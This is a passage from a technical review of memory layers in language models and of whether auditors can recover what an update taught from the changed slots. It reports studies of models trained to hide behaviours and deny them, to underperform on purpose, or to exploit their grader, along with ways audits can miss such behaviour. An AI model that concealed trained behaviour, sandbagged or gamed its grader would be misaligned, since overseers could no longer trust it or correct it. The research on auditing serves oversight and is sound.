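In the examples that Li and colleagues show, the choice of slots follows the word's meaning. In one head, two sentences about financial banks lead to the same slots, and a sentence about a muddy river bank leads to a different one. For a broader test, they used Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, with human labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. They kept 670 pairs in which the word was a single token in the second half of both sentences, since the model can only use the text before a word. The word had the same meaning in 354 of these pairs and different meanings in the other 316.

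If the choice of slot reflects meaning, it should differ more when the meaning differs. Li and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of weights are identical and 1 when they have no slot in common. If one sentence puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two slots and the other puts 0.5 on each, the divergence is 0.15. The average divergence was larger for pairs with different meanings at 117 of the 144 places. A second measure, how many of the two chosen slots the sentences shared, went in the expected direction at 110 places.

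If meaning played no part, the gap would fall in each direction in about 72 of the 144 places, so the pattern is probably real, though the places all processed the same sentences and are not independent tests. The effects are small. The largest gap in average divergence between the two kinds of pair was 0.093, in a head whose gate was almost closed, so the retrieved vector hardly entered the model. After Li and colleagues weighted each pair by its gate, the largest gap was 0.059, and only 15 places had a confidence interval entirely above zero.

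Heads also use their slots unevenly, with the most used slot in a typical head receiving 62% of the weight on the main test text, which leaves less for distinguishing meanings. Li and colleagues note that they did not measure whether the choice of slot affects the model's predictions.

In a matched comparison, choosing slots from the hidden state, which includes context, gave a lower error on unseen text than choosing them from the token alone. The memory lengthened training by only 4% to 8%. It is unknown whether a newly taught fact would be stored in the slot for the right meaning.

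### Values that name a word

All of these designs make the address easier to read but leave the value as a list of numbers. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) makes the value readable. It adds a memory to the open model Qwen3-4B without changing the model's weights. Eleven small networks pick facts out of what a user writes and file them by entity type, entity and relation, for example under a person and that person's profession.

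Wind first trained networks to convert an answer into a vector that would make the model produce it. One such attempt reached 100% accuracy on the facts used in training and 0% on new ones. The method that worked needed no training for the value. To store the answer "chef", the system takes the column for "chef" in the model's own output matrix, rescales it, and uses the result:

v = α · e_w / |e_w|

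where e_w is the column for token w and α sets the strength. (Wind treats the same vectors as rows, because the matrix is stored that way.) The memory adds this vector through the attention mechanism of layer 35, almost at the end of the model, so few later steps can distort it.

Such a value is easy to read, but plain vocabulary projection can still misread it. Suppose the column for "chef" is (1, 0) and the column for "cook" is (2, 1). If the slot stores "chef" with α = 1, its value is (1, 0). The projection then scores "cook" 2 and "chef" 1, because the column for "cook" is longer. Cosine similarity fixes this by comparing only directions. It scores "chef" 1, the maximum possible, and "cook" 0.89.

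This design limits each value to one token. The memory acts only on the first token of the answer, because the model otherwise repeated the stored word in a loop. For an answer of several tokens, such as an unfamiliar surname, the model would have to produce the rest without the memory's help. The value also cannot express that a fact is uncertain or holds only under some condition.

Wind tested the system on 132 cases. It retrieved the right fact in 94.4% of the 54 clean inputs, in 19.4% of the 36 inputs with filler words, missing words or implied subjects, and in 57.6% of cases overall. Most errors came from the address. The network that identifies the relation was right only 47.3% of the time on this benchmark. If it stores someone's brother under "wife", the entry is still readable, but the fact is wrong.

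### Labels from a record of the write

Zhao and Jones at Sakana AI built a self-rewriting memory in which each slot has a label giving the text last written there. In their test, a long text contained several hidden six-digit numbers, each with its own identifier, and the model had to give the number that belonged to "8320", which was 964876.

The model wrote the answer one digit at a time. For each digit, its two memory layers retrieved eight slots each. At the first digit, 7 of the 16 slots had a label from the right line, with 9 as the next token. Several of the others came from lines with different identifiers, such as "97d9", whose number was 831209, probably because every number in the text followed the same wording and only the identifier distinguished the right line. At the second digit, the current token was 9, which narrowed the search, and 13 of the 16 labels pointed to the 6 in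 964876. The model produced the whole number by combining the slots at each step.

It would be easy to conclude that the slots contain readable text, but the labels come from a log. When the memory writes to a slot, the software can note the token and its surroundings, and Zhao and Jones looked up the latest note for each slot that the model retrieved. The slot itself holds a vector. Its update rule makes clear how far the two can differ. If the layer reads the slot once in a chunk of text, the value vector changes by

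ΔVᵢ = g · pᵢ · (target − retrieved mixture)

where g is the gate at that token and pᵢ is the slot's read weight. The target is a vector computed from the next token, and the retrieved mixture is what the eight slots produced together.

Suppose the gate is 1 and all eight slots have a weight of 1/8. Each slot moves by an eighth of the gap, and so does their mixture, because the weights sum to one. Seven eighths of the gap therefore remain after one write, so the label names the new token while the vector still consists mostly of its old contents. This may be one reason a single reading was often not enough. In many set-ups, the model found fewer than 10% of the hidden numbers after one reading and more than 50% after two. The example with 964876 used four readings.

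The label also records only the latest write, so if many facts have changed a slot, it omits most of that slot's history. The label is lost if someone shares the table without the log. Anyone who keeps the log could also alter it, whereas the vectors at least determine what the model does.

Adding these layers also slowed training in one model from 54 examples per second to 19, which Zhao and Jones attribute mainly to less optimised software. When they let a model adapt its memory to six kinds of text in turn, including legal opinions and medical papers, its gains on one kind often disappeared as it adapted to the next.

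### The conflict between readable addresses and readable values

The designs differ in what a reader can see and in whether anyone has taught them new facts:

| Design | What a reader can see | What remains hard to read | Tests with new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemoryLLM* | Every token that activates a row | What the row adds | Left to later research |
| Engram | The phrases that lead to a row, after a search | The row's content, and how open the gate will be | Through EngramEdit, on a model without a gate |
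| EngramEdit | The exact phrase for each update | The new answer | Up to 5,000 edits |
| MoME | The token | Why context favours one slot, and the slot's content | None reported |
| Prometheus Mind | Entity, relation and answer | How the small networks file a fact | 132 short cases |
| Fast-weight memory | The last text written, from a log | The vector itself | Numbers hidden in a text, and six kinds of text |

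Addresses become harder to list as they use more context. There are about 128,000 single tokens, 9.8 billion pairs, and around 10²⁰ four-token phrases, while a hidden state can take a practically unlimited number of values. Short addresses are readable because there are fewer of them, which also makes them crude.

EngramEdit has readable addresses and Prometheus Mind has readable values, but combining them is difficult because a model usually needs the subject and the answer at different tokens. In "the cat in Rising Damp was named", the entry for "Rising Damp" is active at "Damp", but the model has to predict "Vienna" at "named", two tokens later. If the entry's value named "Vienna", the model would be more likely to write "Vienna" straight after every mention of the sitcom. The entry instead has to hold a signal that later layers can use when the cat's name is needed, and there is no reason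 to expect that signal to look like a word.

An entry whose value stands for "Vienna" has to be active at "named" instead. The two-token phrase ending there, "was named", occurs in texts about many other subjects. The four-token phrase "Rising Damp was named" would work, but only for that wording. Prometheus Mind avoids this problem by using separate networks to work out which entity and relation a question is about, but those networks caused most of its errors. A memory layer with ordinary keys can do the same job because the hidden state at "named" already contains information about the title and the cat. That mixture of information also makes its keys hard to read.

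## Can an auditor tell what a model was taught from the changed slots?

Nobody seems to have taught facts to a model with a memory layer and then asked an auditor to recover them from the changed slots. In similar tests on other kinds of update, auditors sometimes recovered nearly every fact and sometimes recovered nothing. The reasons for the difference suggest where an audit of memory slots would work.

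### An audit of one update

Suppose an auditor has a model from before and after an update to its value vectors, but not the training text. The audit could go as follows:

1. Subtract the old table of value vectors from the new one and list the rows that differ.
2. Group the slots whose value changes point in similar directions.
3. Project each group's shared direction onto the vocabulary, using the gates from texts that retrieve the group's slots.
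4. Collect trigger examples for the slots, plus a random sample of weaker reads.
5. Write down which inputs the update affects and what the model should now do on them.
6. Put back the old value vectors of one group at a time and check whether the predicted behaviour disappears.
7. Question both versions of the model about the topic and about neighbouring topics.

An auditor can group the slots by the cosine similarity of their value changes, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If three slots have the value changes (2, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.5), the first two have a similarity of 0.995, and the third has a similarity of at most 0.17 with either. The auditor would group the first two and read two token lists instead of three.

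Slots in one group can still have very different keys. Training on the *Rising Damp* fact might push "Vienna" into two slots, one that the layer reads at the sitcom's title and another that it reads wherever a text names a cat. Both slots would have the same token list, so the auditor would have to compare their trigger examples to connect "Vienna" with the sitcom and the cat.

The restoration test in step 6 needs a number and a control. One natural measure is

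effect = log P(answer, updated model) − log P(answer, updated model with the group restored)

If restoring a group cuts the probability of "Vienna" from 0.60 to 0.03, the effect is 3.0. If restoring the same number of other changed slots cuts it only to 0.55, the effect is 0.09, and the auditor has good reason to think the first group carries the fact. Cai and colleagues used this kind of control when they switched off stored edits. The auditor should write the description before running the test, because it is easy to adjust a description afterwards to fit the result.

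### What the audit costs

Lin and colleagues change 500 slots per fact. With 25 trigger examples for each slot, an auditor would have to read 12,500 passages to check one fact. That is about three times the 4,000 passages (25 for each of 160 keys) that students read in Geva and colleagues' 2020 study of keys. Keeping separate examples for each of the four heads would raise the number to 50,000.

If each passage took 20 seconds to read, the 12,500 passages would take 69 hours. The token lists for the 500 slots would take another 71 hours at the speed Geva and colleagues measured in 2022. In total, an auditor would need three and a half working weeks to learn one cat's name. Lin and colleagues change 10,000 slots for a paragraph of a document, which would give the auditor 250,000 passages to read.

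Grouping the value changes could cut this work to less than three hours, if the 500 changes fell into ten groups and the auditor read one token list and 25 passages for each. Nobody has checked whether the changes in a real update fall into so few groups.

A language model could read all the trigger examples without grouping them first. At 50 tokens per passage, the examples for one fact total 625,000 tokens, a modest amount for current models. The model could also run the restoration test on every group. The amount of reading would then matter less than whether the model draws the right conclusions from it.

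### How well automated auditors use their tools

The best evidence comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, training each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and then not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, investigated each test model and made ten final guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

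With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had an auxiliary model write many varied texts for the test model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals helped less. On test models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. Vocabulary projection of hidden states and sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of test model.

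Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, sometimes it could not separate the useful output from the noise, and sometimes it saw the evidence but did not form a hypothesis from it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of such tools.

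Memory slots are likely to make the noise problem worse. In the cat example, at least two thirds of the 500 changed slots lie outside the core set, and many of their token lists may look meaningless because the layer is halfway up the model. An investigator given all 500 lists could easily pick out a striking but irrelevant one. AuditBench doesn't test this, because its training changed weights throughout the model and taught behaviours instead of single facts. It did find that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. This is mildly encouraging for slots, because sparse memory finetuning has so far mostly taught models from statements and documents.

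### Recovering edited facts from weights

Methods that edit a single fact into a feed-forward layer give a closer comparison, because researchers know which fact to look for. Youssef and colleagues trained a decoder on ROME edits. It outputs only the new answer, so an auditor would learn "Vienna" but not the question it answers.

They also removed edits without the original weights. They decomposed the edited matrix into patterns, ranked these by strength, and deleted up to 15 of the strongest. The model's next word then matched that of the unedited model in 94% of cases for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. This works because a ROME edit dominates the matrix. A change to 500 rows in a table of a million probably doesn't, so an auditor who had only the updated table might be unable to find the changed slots.

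Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closest to a full audit in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. They studied an attacker who compares the weights before and after an edit to find out what the edit was meant to hide. The attacker also knows the editing method and has lists of candidate subjects and question templates that include the right ones.

The attack first looks for the subjects. An edit of this kind builds its weight change partly out of the hidden vector k of the subject's name. After a correction for the statistics of ordinary text, the rows of the weight change therefore lie in the space spanned by the edited subjects' vectors. Singular value decomposition finds that space, and each candidate gets the score

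ρ = |Vᵀk| / |k|

where the columns of V are directions at right angles to one another that span the space. The score is 1 if the candidate's vector lies entirely inside the space and 0 if it is at right angles to it. For a single edit whose direction is (0.6, 0.8), a candidate with the vector (3, 4) scores 1, one with (1, 0) scores 0.6, and one with (4, −3) scores 0.

The attack then looks for the relation by trying every question template with each recovered subject. It compares the entropy H of the next-token prediction, which is 0 when the model is certain, before and after the edit:

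score = (H before − H after) / H after

Suppose the old model gave eight answers equal probability, so that H was 3 bits. A template scores 29 if H falls to 0.1 bits, and 0.03 if H falls only to 2.9 bits. Finally, the attacker runs the highest-scoring template on the old model to find its answer before the edit.

These are the results when Sun and colleagues edited 100 facts at once into Llama3-8B-Instruct with a method called MEMIT:

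| Recovered | CounterFact (sentences to complete) | zsRE (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, from the weights | 99% | 99% |
| Subject, from the two models' outputs alone | 68% | 69% |
| Relation, first guess | 51% | 33% |
| Relation, within 20 guesses | 94% | 76% |
| Original answer, first guess | 32% | 7% |
| Original answer, within 20 guesses | 74% | 42% |

An attacker can easily recover the subject, but the relation is much harder to recover, and errors accumulate before the attacker reaches the answer. Reading the weights helped most with the subject. With ten facts instead of 100, comparing outputs often worked nearly as well, so reading the weights seems to help mainly when an update contains many facts.

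The subject step would not work on memory slots as it stands. Sparse memory finetuning leaves the keys alone, and nothing in a value change is a copy of the subject's hidden vector. But the row numbers could play the same part. An auditor could run each candidate sentence through the old model and measure how much of its read weight falls on changed slots:

overlap = Σᵤ Σᵢ pᵢ(u) / (tokens × heads)

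where u runs over the reads in the sentence, i runs over the changed slots, and pᵢ(u) is the slot's softmax weight. A 20-token sentence makes 2,560 reads, of which about 1.2 would hit one of the 500 changed slots if reads were spread evenly over the table. A sentence about the cat in *Rising Damp* should make many more, because the procedure chose those slots for being specific to such sentences. Nobody seems to have tried this. The relation step needs no adapting because it only compares two models' predictions. It may work less well, though, if a sparse update leaves the model less certain of the new answer than MEMIT does.

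The list of candidates is the least realistic part of the attack, since an auditor seldom has one that is sure to include the right answer. Trigger examples, the texts that retrieve the changed slots, could supply the candidates. If they keep mentioning British sitcoms, the auditor can list sitcoms and their characters.

### Training a model to describe its own update

An auditor could also train a network to turn a weight change directly into words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 finetuned copies of a model. Each copy learned to bring up its own hidden topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of these copies to make a copy name its topic when asked what it had been trained on. They tested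 the adapter on the other 100 copies, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

For Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the copies directly and 1.38 for guessing from their replies to 20 ordinary questions. In a second test, each copy learned 100 invented news stories that all expanded on one headline, and the adapter had to give the headline. It scored 4.22, compared with 1.00 for asking directly. The second test is closer to sparse memory finetuning because the copies had to learn an event, which the adapter then had to summarise in a sentence.

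The adapters learned to give only the kind of description they were trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the three digits of the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of the five models. They suggest that this task may be inherently harder. A network can test whether an input matches a secret without containing the secret in a readable form, just as a program can store a scrambled version of a password and check each attempt against it.

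An auditor of memory slots may have an advantage here, because the log of reads shows which texts retrieve a changed slot. The log helps only if the secret code occurs in the auditor's corpus.

Memory updates would make good training material for such an adapter. Teaching a fact takes one gradient step on one batch, so researchers could produce thousands of labelled updates with little compute. The same memory update also always looks the same to a classifier, because each row of a memory table always belongs to the same key. This isn't true of LoRA updates. A LoRA update is a product of two matrices, and infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same product, so two identical updates can look entirely different. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) classifies LoRA updates from the weights alone, without running the model, and has to convert every update to a standard form first.

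In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter of this kind on a much wider range of behaviours, and it transferred better. They tested it on the AuditBench models, which had learned their behaviours by quite different methods. An investigator using the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads internals. The adapter's lead over other tools may be small, since Sheshadri and colleagues measured 58.0% for their best tool.

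Model size mattered more than anything else Shenoy and colleagues changed. Across three Qwen3 models, the share of held-out behaviours the adapter could report rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Lin and colleagues' model has 1.3 billion parameters, or about twice that with its memory table, so it might be too small to describe its own update even if the slots contain everything necessary. A larger model could instead read the token lists and trigger examples, but it would not have direct access to what the smaller model computes.

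### Reading activations instead of weights

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied how finetuning changes a model's hidden vectors on text unrelated to the training data. They ran the original and finetuned models on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer vector from the finetuned model's and averaged the differences over the texts. They then decoded these averages into tokens. Adding the averages to the hidden vectors while the model answered ordinary prompts tended to produce text like the training data.

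An investigator built on GPT-5 received this material for 33 finetuned models and could send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad aim of the finetuning in 91% of cases, while an investigator with only chat access did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Identifying the details was much harder. The first investigator scored at least 4 out of 5 on them for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. For models that had learned a set of false facts, naming the topic counted as identifying the aim. In one example, the investigator worked out that a model had learned about baking and technical recipes, but that alone does not tell an auditor which claims about baking were false.

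Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learned to lean towards one topic all the time because every training text was about it. When they mixed the training texts with an equal number of unrelated ones, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting.

In a model with one memory layer, such traces would be faint in an average over random web text, because the two versions differ only where a text retrieves changed slots. If reads were spread evenly, about 6% of tokens would retrieve one of the 500 changed slots, and the real figure should be lower because the procedure avoids slots that ordinary text uses. An auditor who has the slots can instead compute the differences on the texts that retrieve them. This would give the same decoding methods a much stronger signal, though nobody has tested it.

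A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, trains a verbaliser to describe a hidden vector in a paragraph and a second network to rebuild the vector from that paragraph. Training rewards paragraphs from which the vector can be rebuilt. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied verbalisers for four models to finetuned copies of those models that had not been used to train the verbalisers. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it.

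The verbaliser's paragraph named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. A verbaliser might repeat words from the text, so Torrielli and colleagues also looked only at prompts that contained none of the three words and were the same for all three copies of a model. On these prompts, the verbaliser named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. This is a strong control because only the copies' weights differed.

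The result shows that a verbaliser can still work after the model it describes is updated, which matters for slots because nobody would want to train a new one after every new fact. But the copies were hinting at their word throughout the conversation, so they represented it at many positions. A model that has learned the name of a sitcom cat would probably not represent "Vienna" until a text mentions the sitcom, so the auditor would still need trigger examples to know where to apply the verbaliser. The verbaliser's paragraph would also describe everything in the hidden vector, so the auditor would have to compare paragraphs from the old and new versions of the model to find what the slots had added.

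### Updates that are hard to describe

Even a perfect list of promoted tokens leaves out how the subject and the answer are related. Suppose "Vienna" is on the list and the trigger examples mention *Rising Damp* and cats. The update may have taught the model that the cat is named Vienna, that it comes from Vienna, or that its scenes were filmed there. Sun and colleagues met this problem with the band Anaal Nathrakh. The true template was about where the band was created, but the edited model had also become more certain on several other location templates, such as where something was developed, and the true one fell in the ranking. An auditor has to question the model to identify the relation, and should include questions that distinguish close alternatives.

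A related risk is that the model has learned to say a word without learning the fact. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) stored facts as vectors that a gate adds to the hidden states of models with two and nine billion parameters. When a stored vector was read through the output matrix, the fact's word ranked about 70,000th in the vocabulary halfway through the network and entered the top ten only in about the last sixth. The models answered 94% of yes/no questions about the facts correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but they did not use the stored versions. Before writing "the model now knows that the cat is named Vienna", an auditor would have to check more than whether the model can complete the sentence.

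Habits and preferences raise a different problem. Suppose an update teaches a model to flatter its users in every reply. This habit needs slots that every reply retrieves, but the selection rule avoids slots that the layer reads on most text. If the background counts come from web pages, the rule might select slots that the layer reads mainly in chat-formatted text. Their trigger examples would then have nothing in common except being conversations. The token lists might still contain words of praise, but an auditor would have to take the lack of a theme in the triggers as the sign of a general habit.

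A preference can also come from training text that never mentions it. Minder and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to love cats using only sequences of numbers. When they decoded its activation differences, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the ten most likely tokens. Even "cat" had a probability of only about 0.003, but the investigator still identified the preference. It is unclear whether sparse memory finetuning could produce this effect, because a question about favourite animals may not retrieve the slots that number sequences retrieve. If it could, the trigger examples would be lists of numbers, and an auditor who relied on them would describe the update incorrectly.

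A model's habits can share a purpose that no single habit reveals. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model trained to have 52 habits, all of which exploited the program that graded its answers. With their adapter, the model's answers acknowledged 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the aim behind them. An auditor who describes changed slots group by group could easily end up with a similar list of habits and miss their shared purpose.

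To find side effects, researchers usually try unrelated prompts. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, at least 98% of the replies to 50 unrelated prompts were the same, token for token, with and without the memory. A small sample like that can miss rare effects. If 50 prompts show no change at all, up to about 6% of similar prompts could still be affected. With a single memory layer, an auditor can do better by computing the size of the change at every token in the log of reads:

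d(x) = |Σᵢ pᵢ(x) Δvᵢ|

An auditor can sort ten million tokens by d without running the model again, then start with the tokens that have the largest d and are unrelated to the described fact. The sum matters because many weak reads can add up to more than one strong read. One slot with a weight of 0.5 and a value change of length 2 gives d = 1.0, while 30 slots with weights of 0.02 and the same value change give d = 1.2.

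The most dangerous outcome is a plausible but wrong description. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter often wrongly attributed behaviours from its own training set to the models it described, especially when they applied it to the original model, which had learned none of them. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that were underperforming on purpose, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that were not. At these rates, if one model in ten underperformed on purpose, only about 19% of such reports would be true. An auditor who reads slots runs the same risk, because 500 token lists contain enough material to support a plausible story about almost anything.

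### The missing experiment

These studies leave open whether an auditor can tell what a model was taught from its changed slots. A small experiment could answer this. Researchers would take a model with one memory layer and train a separate copy on each of a few hundred facts, so that every update contains one fact. The facts should be invented. Otherwise, an auditor that saw changed slots about Walter Hagen and golf could guess from general knowledge that the fact was about the British Open, and the test would measure what the auditor already knew.

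Different auditors would then get different material:

| What the auditor gets | What its score would show |
|---|---|
| The changed slots, with their value changes, gates and trigger examples | How much of a fact the slots reveal |
| As many random slots, with value changes of the same lengths in random directions | How much an auditor can make up from noise |
| The changed slots of a different fact | Whether the answer depends on the slots at all |
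| The updated model to question, but no slots | What an auditor can learn without reading anything |
| The changed slots and the updated model | Whether the slots help in practice |

Each auditor would name the subject, relation and object, both without options and by choosing from 100 candidates for each. A random guess among the candidates has a 1% chance of being right. The three parts need separate scores because Sun and colleagues' results suggest that they differ greatly in difficulty. With 200 facts, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Some updates should come from training on ordinary text that teaches nothing new, to show how often an auditor reports a fact that isn't there.

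The comparison with questioning alone matters most in practice. In AuditBench, ordinary chat revealed a third of the hidden behaviours, partly because habits such as flattery show up in almost any conversation. But an auditor without a hint could ask thousands of questions without ever touching on a single obscure fact, such as one about *Rising Damp*. Slots should therefore help most with isolated facts, even if the auditor only uses them to choose what to ask about.

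A reasonable standard for calling an update legible would have four requirements. Auditors who can inspect the changed slots should recover all three parts of a fact clearly more often than auditors who can only question the model. Their descriptions should correctly predict the model's answers to new questions, including ones that the update should not affect. Restoring the slots they name to their original values should remove the fact and little else. If the update taught the model nothing, the auditors should not report a fact.

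The test should then move from one fact per update to ten and then a thousand, where changes to the same slots begin to overlap. For comparison, it could include edits stored under exact word sequences, because the auditor can look up the subject of such an edit in an index and only has to work out the rest.
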